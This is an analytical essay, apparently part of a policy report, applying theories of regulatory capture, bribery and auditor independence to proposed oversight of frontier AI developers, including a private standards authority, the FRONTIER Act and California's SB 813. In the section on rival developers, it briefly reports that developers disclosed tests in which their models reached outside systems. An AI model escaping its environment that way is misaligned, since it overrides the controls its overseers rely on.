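In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), the legal scholar Richard Posner considered Stigler's theory the most promising explanation of regulation, but saw significant weaknesses in it and in the research behind it. He was more critical of the alternatives. He objected that the public interest theory, which holds that governments regulate to correct market failures, does not explain how a public need becomes a law. Theories like Bernstein's, in which industries gradually take over their regulators, do not explain why an industry strong enough to capture an agency could not have prevented the agency's creation.

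Stigler answers that the industry may have wanted the agency from the start. In his theory, other groups can also capture an agency, including the industry's customers, whom Posner thought agencies often favored.

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman put the theory into mathematical form and dropped the idea that a single industry takes everything. His politician sets a regulated price, p. A higher price raises the producers' profit, π, and wins their support, but it costs the politician support among consumers. If M is the politician's majority, which depends on both p and π, the price that maximizes it satisfies

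(∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp) = −∂M/∂p.

The left side is the support gained from producers by raising the price slightly, and the right side is the support lost among consumers. At the price a monopolist would choose, profit is at its peak, so a slight increase adds nothing to it and the left side is zero. The increase would still lose support among consumers, so the politician chooses a lower price. Producers earn more than they would under competition but less than they would as a monopoly.

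The same reasoning applies to how lenient a politician makes an adjudicator. Let L be leniency on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose developers give the politician 40√L units of support, and the public takes away 2.5 × L. An extra point of leniency then gains the politician about 20/√L units and loses 2.5, so the best choice is L = 64, where the two are equal. If an alarming accident draws the public's attention and doubles its resentment to 5 units per point, the best choice falls to L = 16, which still gives developers some leniency, but much less.

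In Gary Becker's 1983 model, groups on both sides compete to apply political pressure. The outcome depends on how well each side organizes compared with the other, so an industry that organizes badly can still beat a public that organizes worse. The model also predicts that the most wasteful favors will meet the strongest resistance. In the testing example, the public loses $1.67 for every dollar the developers gain. If the rule cost the public $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the public would have three times as much reason to fight it, but the developers would have no more reason to defend it.

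In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how a law that serves private interests can be presented as serving the public. Baptists supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays for sincere moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable justification, and both groups had an interest in making sure the laws worked. Politicians can pass such laws more easily, so Yandle expected more regulation than Stigler's theory alone would predict. The bootleggers' profit does not show that the laws were bad.

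### From a federal watchdog to a private one

By the summer of 2026, the leading US developers had a practical reason to want a regulator, because the government was already restricting them case by case. In June, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's actions excessive.

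In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organization that regulates US brokers under authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a plan in which a board of independent technical experts would review AI models, with federal oversight and industry funding. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who are bitter rivals, both praised the idea.

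The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. Claims Journal reported that the plan was meant to appease both AI companies frustrated by inconsistent oversight and Wall Street firms worried about AI's cybersecurity risks. Both industries would have a larger role in setting standards, it reported. This looks more like Becker's contest between interest groups than Stigler's single industry seeking regulation. Banks stood to lose from lax AI security and, unlike the general public, were organized enough to press for something better.

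Industry and the administration did not converge on a regulator of this kind, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested on July 23 that they soon could. The federal plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

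Google, OpenAI and Anthropic kept working on a private version. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that they had been discussing one even before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three were working together. By late September they had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

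The founders have not said publicly what enforcement powers the authority would have, so it is unclear whether it would be an adjudicator. It might investigate members and fine or expel those that broke its standards, or it might publish the standards and leave auditors to apply them. No launch appears to have been announced by early December.

Meanwhile the White House backed a looser form of self-regulation. On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

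1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
4. an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no enforcement mechanism had been announced. A company that ignored its auditor would answer to its own directors. The accord itself adds no legal requirement, but the attorney general could enforce its promises under SB 53 if a company copied them into its California safety framework.

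The signers and their allies disagreed about how much their voluntary scheme had settled. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

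### A cartel or a safety body?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the private plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he objected over who would write the rules, who could take part and who would benefit.

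Stigler's list suggests how such a body could work as a cartel. Suppose certifying a model costs $20 million. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer that makes $20 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that makes $100 million. If the standards exempted models already on the market, newcomers would bear even more of the cost. Standards could also suppress substitutes. A requirement to monitor every user would be manageable for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but close to impossible for one that lets people download its models and run them privately. An agreement to slow releases could protect prices, since each company would have less reason to cut prices in response to a rival's new model.

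The founders' case starts with Hassabis's argument that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract top technical staff and pay for the computing power used in testing. Clear standards would also spare developers sudden restrictions like those in June. And the companies asked for federal oversight first, which a cartel seems unlikely to do.

By Stigler's reasoning, only the state can force outsiders to obey a cartel's rules, so the request for federal oversight fits the cartel theory as well as it fits a sincere concern for safety. The private authority would have much less power to exclude anyone, since Cohere could ignore it unless large customers, insurers or government buyers began to insist on its certificates. The fear of exclusion is therefore a stronger objection to a federal body. But a federal body would probably have had to listen to smaller companies,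 as the makers of the oil quotas did, while three founders can write private standards without them. That makes Gomez's complaint about who gets to participate stronger against the private authority.

The industry isn't united either. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against an industry standards body. He signed the White House accord two weeks later, but no outside body enforces it. His reported opposition counts against the view that the whole industry wants a regulator, though it would make sense if the three founders expected to gain at Meta's expense.

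Yandle's story fits only partly. Large developers could be the bootleggers and safety advocates the Baptists, but the same company can be both, and some prominent people who want AI regulated do not want this kind of regulation. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough.

The standards would be better evidence about the cartel charge than anyone's motives. The charge becomes much weaker if the requirements rise with a model's measured danger and force the founders to take costly steps they were not already taking. It becomes stronger if the standards largely describe the founders' existing practices and apply to small developers whose models pose little risk. Even then, a rule can serve both an industry and the public, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out about regulation generally.

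### When rivals want a finding of breach

Stigler's theory is easiest to apply when a whole industry wants the same thing. A lenient testing rule may help every developer, but a finding that one developer breached its commitments hurts that developer and may send its customers to the others. Posner saw a similar difficulty in older capture theories, which could not predict whether the Interstate Commerce Commission would favor railroads, truckers or barge lines, since it regulated all three.

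A rival has to weigh the customers it would gain against the risk that the same ruling will later be used against it. Let G be the value of those customers, r the chance that the ruling later catches the rival too, and C what that would cost. The rival gains from a finding of breach if

G > r × C.

Suppose a finding costs the accused developer $300 million and brings each of two rivals $60 million in new business. If a finding against either rival would also cost it $300 million, that rival should favor severity when r is below 20 percent and leniency when r is above it.

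Rivals should therefore be most lenient about failings they share. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems, so a ruling that such an escape breaks a safety commitment would threaten all three. But if the complaint that OpenAI left promised risk tiers out of its system cards were upheld, a rival that publishes everything its own framework promises would have little to fear and might welcome the ruling.

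Whether the rivals get a finding of breach depends on how the adjudicator makes decisions. If r is 10 percent, a finding gives each rival a net gain of $30 million, or $60 million between them, and costs the accused $300 million. If influence depends on spending, as in Stigler's political market, the accused can outspend both rivals together five to one, and a real breach may go undeclared. But if each of the three developers has a vote, the rivals win two to one, even when the evidence is weak. Barring the accused from voting on its own case would make a false finding even easier.

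A developer outside the founding group would be worse off, because it could not vote on any case. The members could also word the ruling narrowly enough to exclude their own practices, which would lower r and remove their main reason for restraint.

In a voluntary body, however, a member that expects to lose $300 million can resign if leaving would cost it less. The threat of resignation protects guilty members as well as innocent ones targeted by jealous rivals. A federal version could have removed the option to resign by making membership compulsory, as US law does for most brokers.

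## Collusion, and developers who choose or pay their judge

Stigler's theory concerns what industries and politicians want, and mostly leaves out the official who decides a case. In 1986 the French economist Jean Tirole published a model in which that official also has interests and may accept something in return for silence. He and Jean-Jacques Laffont later used the same approach to explain regulatory capture. Their model can be used to calculate how large a reward would keep an adjudicator honest. But a developer that chooses or pays its own judge may not need a secret deal to get a favorable decision.

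### The price of silence

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models a principal, an agent and a supervisor. The principal sets the rules and pays the other two. The agent does the work and knows something the principal does not. The principal hires the supervisor to find it out, but the supervisor sometimes finds no proof. Any proof is hard evidence, which the supervisor can hide but cannot forge. When the supervisor reports finding nothing, the principal cannot tell whether that is true, so the agent can gain by paying the supervisor to hide proof.

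Laffont and Tirole applied the idea to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the supervisor, and a monopoly with either low or high costs is the agent. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one can put in less effort and keep the difference as profit. If the agency has proof that costs are low, the firm will pay up to the value of that profit to keep the proof from Congress. A high-cost firm has no reason to pay because it has nothing to hide.

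Buying an official's silence is wasteful because a firm can rarely pay in cash. It pays in favors, such as travel, hospitality or the prospect of a job, which tend to be worth less to the official than they cost the firm. Suppose the firm must spend 1 + k dollars to give the official one dollar of value.

Now put a bond in place of the monopoly's profit. An adjudicator has logs proving that a developer broke its promise, and presenting them will cost the developer its bond, B. The developer will spend at most B on silence, which delivers at most B/(1 + k) to the adjudicator. If R is what the adjudicator gains by presenting the evidence, in money or in career, no deal is possible when

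R ≥ B/(1 + k).

If the bond is $100 million and k is 4, the developer spends five dollars for each dollar of value it offers. Its best offer is therefore worth $20 million, and the reward has to be at least that much. If the reward is smaller, there is a price at which both sides do better by burying the logs.

Rewards on that scale exist, though not for judges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases, and $20 million is 20 percent of the bond, which is within that range.

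A finding of breach can also cost the developer more than the bond. If it drives away $300 million of business as well, the developer has $400 million at stake and the reward has to rise to $80 million. Making favors more expensive lowers the reward needed. If rules on gifts, private meetings and later employment raised k from 4 to 9, a $100 million stake would require a reward of only $10 million. Such rules can therefore help even when they do not stop every favor.

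### Why a bigger bond can fail

A larger bond deters more as long as a real breach still leads to a finding, but the size of the bond also affects the chance of a finding.

If the reward stays at $20 million and k at 4, then with a $100 million bond the adjudicator presents the evidence and the developer loses $100 million. With a $300 million bond, the developer could offer favors worth up to $60 million to the adjudicator, who would accept anything above $20 million. A developer that bargains well gives favors worth a little over $20 million, which cost it about $100 million. Tripling the bond therefore adds almost nothing to the cost of breaking the promise, and because there is no longer a finding, customers and insurers never learn of the breach. If the adjudicator gets no reward, a few cheap favors may be enough to keep it from presenting the evidence, and then a bond of any size deters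 very little.

Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce what the firm can gain from collusion. In their model, Congress gives the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, so less of its profit depends on what the agency reveals. This sacrifices some efficiency but makes the agency harder to bribe. Applied to a bond, the remedy means setting the bond's size according to the reward and protections the adjudicator actually has.

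They also found that an interest group has more power when it wants information hidden than when it wants it revealed. If the government rewards an adjudicator for presenting evidence, the adjudicator will do so without encouragement from a rival developer or a watchdog. Only the accused developer has a reason to offer the adjudicator more than that reward, to keep the evidence hidden.

### Two adjudicators instead of one

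In *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999), Laffont and David Martimort considered whether dividing a regulator's powers would help prevent collusion. In their model, a firm has private information about two parts of its business. A single regulator who watches both parts knows exactly how much the firm would gain from the regulator's silence, and can take a bribe for staying silent about both. Two regulators who each watch one part know less about the firm's total gain, so each is in a worse position to strike a corrupt bargain.

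Suppose two adjudicators both hold the logs and either can present them alone. The developer must pay both to stay silent, which costs at least 2 × R × (1 + k), where R is the reward each adjudicator could collect. That exceeds a $100 million bond once R reaches $10 million, half the reward a single adjudicator would need. The total reward is still $20 million if both collect. It drops to $10 million if only the first to come forward collects, because either adjudicator can still expect the full $10 million for breaking a joint silence.

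The effect of dividing power between adjudicators depends heavily on which power is divided. If a finding needs both adjudicators' signatures, the developer has to buy only one of them to block it. Each then needs the full $20 million, so the pair costs twice as much as a single adjudicator. California's system is closer to this arrangement, because a finding under SB 53 needs both the attorney general and a court. With overlapping powers, a second office could bring the case if the first did nothing.

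Overlap also has drawbacks. Two offices duplicate each other's work, and each may leave the tedious part of an investigation to the other. They could also agree between themselves to stay silent, especially if they deal with the same few developers year after year.

### Evidence that people can argue about

All of these calculations assume hard evidence, but breach cases also involve opinion. A system card that lacks the promised risk tiers is hard evidence, because anyone can check it. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy is a matter of opinion, because honest experts could disagree about what the test results show.

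An adjudicator who receives $20 million for finding a breach has an incentive to resolve such disagreements against the developer, so the reward produces false findings as well as preventing missed breaches. A smaller reward of $5 million creates a different danger, because the adjudicator could threaten an innocent developer with a finding and take favors worth up to $20 million to drop it.

Fahad Khalil, Jacques Lawarrée and Sungho Yun found in *Bribery versus Extortion* (2010) that rewards meant to stop supervisors from taking bribes create incentives for extortion, and that tolerating some bribery can be better than inviting extortion. Extortion removes a firm's reason to behave well because it punishes firms that did, whereas bribery at least makes a guilty firm pay something.

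Even hard evidence can mislead if the adjudicator selects it. An adjudicator who is rewarded for incriminating logs has a reason to suppress exonerating ones. Rewarding accuracy would be safer than rewarding findings of wrongdoing, but it requires someone who can check the adjudicator's report.

The model assumes that everyone has a price and that the two sides trust each other to carry out an illegal bargain no court would enforce. In practice, many officials would refuse, and a government that paid all of them $20 million would waste most of the money. Nobody has measured k for AI developers, so the $20 million is only an illustration. But whatever the exact figures, a larger stake makes silence worth more, and costlier favors make it harder to buy.

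### Polluters who hired their auditors

A firm that hires its own judge can reward that judge much more easily. It has to buy an audit from someone anyway, so choosing a lenient auditor costs it nothing extra and breaks no law. Neither side has to promise anything, because an auditor who wants to be hired again next year can guess what the client would like to read.

A large experiment in India tested how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat set up a scheme in which heavily polluting factories had to submit reports from private environmental auditors, whom the factories chose and paid. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try an alternative, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

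They took 473 factories and divided them at random. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made these changes over two years:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- they sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings came close to the repeat measurements.

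Under the old system, a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

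Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully on the factories in the reformed group. Incompetence or a shortage of good equipment can't easily explain this, since the same firms took accurate readings when they had a reason to.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment's results cannot separate the effect of each. Copying only the central payment might achieve much less. Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable number, while a second team testing an AI model may choose different prompts or give the model different tools, and reach a different answer even if nobody cheated.

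### Brokers who know their arbitrators

Investors with claims against US brokers usually have to use arbitration run by FINRA, the industry-funded body that Hassabis took as his model for an AI regulator. Both sides help choose the arbitrators. FINRA sends them a randomly generated list, and each side strikes some names and ranks the rest. Arbitrators earn fees for a case only if the parties select them.

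Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about two decades of these cases in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018). Because the lists are random, the researchers could compare the arbitrators the parties chose with those they could have chosen. Arbitrators with a record of industry-friendly awards were about 40 percent more likely to be chosen. The researchers argue that a brokerage learns who is lenient by appearing in many cases, while most customers appear once and know very little about anyone on the list.

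This result can arise even when both sides have equal rights to strike arbitrators. Suppose five arbitrators would find a breach in 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of similar cases. Choosing one at random gives an average of 50 percent. If each side instead strikes two, the developer, which knows their records, removes the two harshest, while the complainant, who does not, removes two of the other three at random. The average falls to 40 percent, though none of the arbitrators has changed how they decide. If the complainant also knew the records and struck the two most lenient, the arbitrator at 50 percent would remain.

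Arbitrators can also adjust to how they are chosen. Egan and his colleagues estimated that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by about $60,000. They attributed about 40 percent of that increase to the pool, which leans toward industry because arbitrators compete to be chosen. Even a well-informed customer, who can avoid the arbitrators on the list who most favor industry, cannot correct the lean of the whole list. These estimates come from a calibrated economic model, so they are less certain than the Gujarat results.

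In the same model, higher fees make each case more attractive, so arbitrators compete harder to please whoever chooses them. This benefits customers who know the arbitrators' records and hurts those who do not, so paying arbitrators better may not fix the problem.

The same effect could occur if a bond contract sent disputes to arbitration. The developer might appear in every dispute about its frameworks and could afford to study every arbitrator's rulings, while a customer would probably appear only once. A watchdog that published arbitrators' records would narrow the gap, but only if the rulings were public, and arbitration is often confidential.

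### Traders who vote on defaults

In the credit default swap market, parties with money at stake decide whether a borrower has defaulted. A credit default swap is a contract that pays the buyer if a named borrower, such as a company or a country, defaults. Whether a default has occurred is often debatable, and thousands of contracts may depend on the answer. Since 2009, regional panels called Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees have made that decision for the whole market at once.

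A full committee has 15 voting members, of whom 10 are dealers, mostly large banks, and 5 are investment firms. The committee needs an 80 percent majority, or 12 votes, to declare that a default has or has not happened. If neither answer gets 12 votes, three outside experts review the question. If more than 60 percent of the members favored one answer, the experts can reverse it only if all three agree. The committees publish how each member voted.

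Critics object that committee members trade the contracts they rule on. A bank may vote on whether a default has occurred while holding swaps that would cost it millions if one has. The complaint was loudest over Greece. On March 1, 2012, the European committee decided unanimously that the country's debt restructuring had not yet triggered the contracts, and critics asked what the swaps were for if they did not cover this. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders into the exchange, the committee decided unanimously that the restructuring had triggered the contracts.

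In *CDS Zombies* (2012), Anna Gelpern and Mitu Gulati offered an explanation that does not rely on the members' trading positions. They suggested that a strictly literal reading of the contracts may have let the industry reconcile competing demands from governments and traders while keeping control of its market. The unanimous votes are also hard to explain by simple self-interest, since the members probably did not all hold the same position. But the episode doesn't show that the conflicts of interest are harmless, because the Greek decision was the most closely watched the committees had made, and a biased vote would be easier to cast on an obscure company.

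Such a committee has some natural balance. Every dollar a seller of protection loses goes to a buyer, and a bank that sells protection on one borrower buys it on another. A panel of AI developers would not have this balance, because all of them are potential defendants and the public, which gains most from a correct finding, has no seat. With five developers voting under an 80 percent rule, a finding would need four votes, so the accused and one ally could block it. Barring the accused from voting would not help. 80 percent of the remaining four votes is 3.2, so all four developers would have to agree, and one ally could still block the finding. Outside reviewers would then decide most contested cases. The three companies planning the Standards Authority have not said who would vote on what.

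### Licensed verifiers for AI

Lawmakers have mostly preferred a different arrangement, in which government-licensed private experts judge developers. These bodies are usually called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with four cosponsors, would create two kinds of outside checker.

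Any developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety framework and describe any material deviation, which is very nearly a finding of breach.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would mainly assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes this approach, described verification as "not an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word" and compared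 it to a crash test instead. But under the FRONTIER Act the verifier would also determine whether the developer had followed its framework.

Neither checker could impose a fine. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, would have to sue, for up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 100 days could cost $100 million, the same as the bond in the earlier example. A lawsuit would probably start from the checker's report, so a developer would have a strong interest in what the report contains.

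The bill bans the most blatant kind of payment, an auditor's fee that depends on the result, and bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other. It has no such rule on fees for verifiers, who would have the larger job. It leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to regulations that a new under secretary of commerce would write within 180 days, although a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the industry to get a license. Developers would choose their own auditors and verifiers, and could switch to others later.

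Other parts of the bill would make a dishonest report riskier. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not quietly negotiate over the finished version. The under secretary could order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. A verifier would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

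The bill does not appear to have become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed it still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one of the bill's cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and for new language on containing models. No AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said that attempts to pass binding safeguards had stalled in Congress.

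If the bill did pass, it would displace much of the existing state enforcement. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts as the targets of a clause limiting state laws on frontier AI safety.

### California's voluntary version

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on verifiers, SB 813, on September 9, together with a companion law, AB 1405, that creates a public registry of AI auditors. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, which is much milder than the federal bill. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating verifiers. The law does not require developers to hire a verifier. A verifier may take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

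Earlier versions of the law gave developers a powerful reason to seek verification. At first, certification would have been a defense against lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence a court can consider. That makes a certificate less valuable, so developers have less reason to seek verification. By the same logic, they also have less reason to corrupt it.

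The June 16 version of California's SB 813 would have set up a state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Fathom sponsored the bill, and several technology trade associations opposed it. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI called California's new laws a step in the right direction but wanted the federal government to require independent assessments.

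AB 1405 adds some protection against the favors in Tirole's model. According to CalMatters, an auditor may not negotiate for or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would likely impair the auditor's independence. The state can remove violators from the registry.

Compared with the Gujarat experiment, both schemes keep the features that the researchers replaced.

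| | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | Can pay depend on the result? | Does anyone repeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Private terms | Not routinely |
| Gujarat, experiment | Random draw | Central pool | Only on accuracy, in year two | Yes, for a random sample |
| FRONTIER Act auditor | The developer | The developer | No | No provision |
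| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer | Probably the developer | Left to regulation | If the government orders it |
| SB 813 verifier | Whoever wants an assessment | Often the company assessed | No | No provision |

### Does competition keep verifiers honest?

Supporters of private verification argue that competition will make verifiers better. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorize several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. Developers would join voluntarily and receive protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom.

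The case for competition among verifiers is that government agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies do, and fixed rules go out of date quickly. Verifiers that had to win business would have a reason to hire good people and keep their methods current. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, add that much of the necessary expertise already exists outside the developers, in organizations such as METR and Apollo Research. Requiring verification by law would create a market for that expertise and, they expect, attract more of it.

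However, the Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that competition under these schemes favors what developers want, because they are the customers. If developers select and pay their verifiers, a verifier with high standards may lose work to one with lower standards. The Council on Foreign Relations compared this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies that took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

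Whether a verifier profits from honesty depends on how much it would lose if caught in a dishonest report. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each worth $20 million in future profit, and an adverse report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the client. An honest adverse report then costs it an expected $10 million. If the verifier would lose its license when caught, and with it all $100 million in future profit, honesty is more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. A verifier with a single client would lose only $20 million with its license, so the chance of exposure has to be above 50 percent.

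Competition among verifiers can help, but frontier AI offers them very few customers. If a dozen verifiers compete for five or six very large developers, many will depend on one client. Fewer verifiers with more clients each would have more to lose from a scandal, but a market with two or three firms is not very competitive, and the government might hesitate to revoke the license of a verifier that half the industry relied on.

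A verifier that approves weak safeguards may also go undetected for years, and most weak safeguards will never face the attack or accident that would expose them. The power to repeat an assessment therefore matters more than the threat to revoke a license after a failure. The FRONTIER Act gives the under secretary that power but does not require the under secretary to use it regularly.

The institute would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimated a danger to win a client would pay for the mistake with its own capital. This would improve on a verifier with little to lose, but an insurer with $5 billion in capital cannot lose more than that, even if a model does $100 billion in damage. It therefore has too little reason to worry about the worst cases. It would also care about claims rather than breaches. If a developer skipped a promised test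 and no claim followed, the developer would have broken its commitment at no cost to its insurer.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to keep private auditors but reduce developers' influence over them. They call for disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also urge prompt exploration of payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A separate nonprofit would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that assess AI developers, and so would be subject to these rules.

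The Gujarat design would go further by having the government choose a verifier at random from those qualified and set the price. The FRONTIER Act would already have large developers pay fees to cover the cost of a federal registry, and a similar fee could pay for verification. Security would complicate this, since each new verifier would need access to some of a company's most valuable secrets. Random selection would also make little difference at first, because only a few organizations can do the work, and some of them already have contracts with the developers they would be judging.

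## The revolving door between adjudicators and developers

Even if a government picks verifiers at random and sets their fees, the verifiers' staff may want to work for the developers they judge. Lawyers in an attorney general's office may want to as well. The revolving door is the movement of staff in either direction between an overseeing body and the firms it oversees. Researchers have studied its effects on lawyers, bank supervisors, patent examiners and credit analysts, and their results seem to conflict. Some found that officials who later joined industry had been unusually tough, while others found that they had done favors for the firms that hired them.

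### Five mechanisms and what they predict

Officials who hope a developer will hire them may go easy on it, which is the usual worry, but the same hope can make them stricter, because a strong case shows their skill to potential employers. An official who used to work for the developer may feel loyal to it, but may also know exactly which logs to ask for. A developer can also hire an official's former colleagues to argue its side, which may soften a decision even if the official has never worked in industry and never plans to.

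| Mechanism | Findings against the developer concerned | Findings against other developers | When the pattern should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency to win a job | Fewer | Unchanged, unless they might also hire the official | Before the official leaves, especially when developers are hiring |
| Severity to display skill | More | More | Before the official leaves, especially when developers are hiring |
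| Past job: loyalty | Fewer | Unchanged | Soon after the official arrives |
| Past job: knowledge | More accurate, in either direction | Somewhat more accurate | Until the knowledge goes out of date |
| Former colleagues appear for the developer | Fewer | Unchanged | Once the colleagues change sides |

To tell these apart, a researcher would need to know who decided each case, where that person worked before and afterwards, and who represented the developer. The records would have to include complaints that the office dropped, since a favor is easiest to hide there. Ideally, the office would have assigned cases by lottery. The researcher would also need a later check on whether each decision was right, because otherwise a skilled official looks the same as an official who wrongly finds many breaches.

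### Tougher on average

The lawyers who bring cases for the SEC, the US securities regulator, do much the same job as those who would bring a case against an AI developer for breaching its safety commitments. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed the careers of 336 of these SEC lawyers, who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. The final version came out in 2015 as *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*.

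About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms, and in cases with monetary damages they had won larger sums than their colleagues. The difference was clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the 75th percentile on that measure was associated with 28 percent higher damages, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of the SEC charging the chief executive personally. This makes sense if such firms hire for skill, since a defense firm doesn't pay its clients' penalties and gets more business when the SEC is aggressive.

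The study covers only cases that the SEC filed. The agency does not release data on people it investigated but never charged, so the results would miss any case a lawyer quietly dropped. To address this, deHaan and his colleagues looked at cases with heavy media coverage, which are harder to drop. If lawyers bound for private firms were dropping the cases they wanted to go easy on, they should have brought milder charges in these cases instead, but the study did not find this. That is indirect evidence at best, and the missing data matter a great deal for a breach adjudicator, because in California a real breach can go undeclared if the attorney general does nothing.

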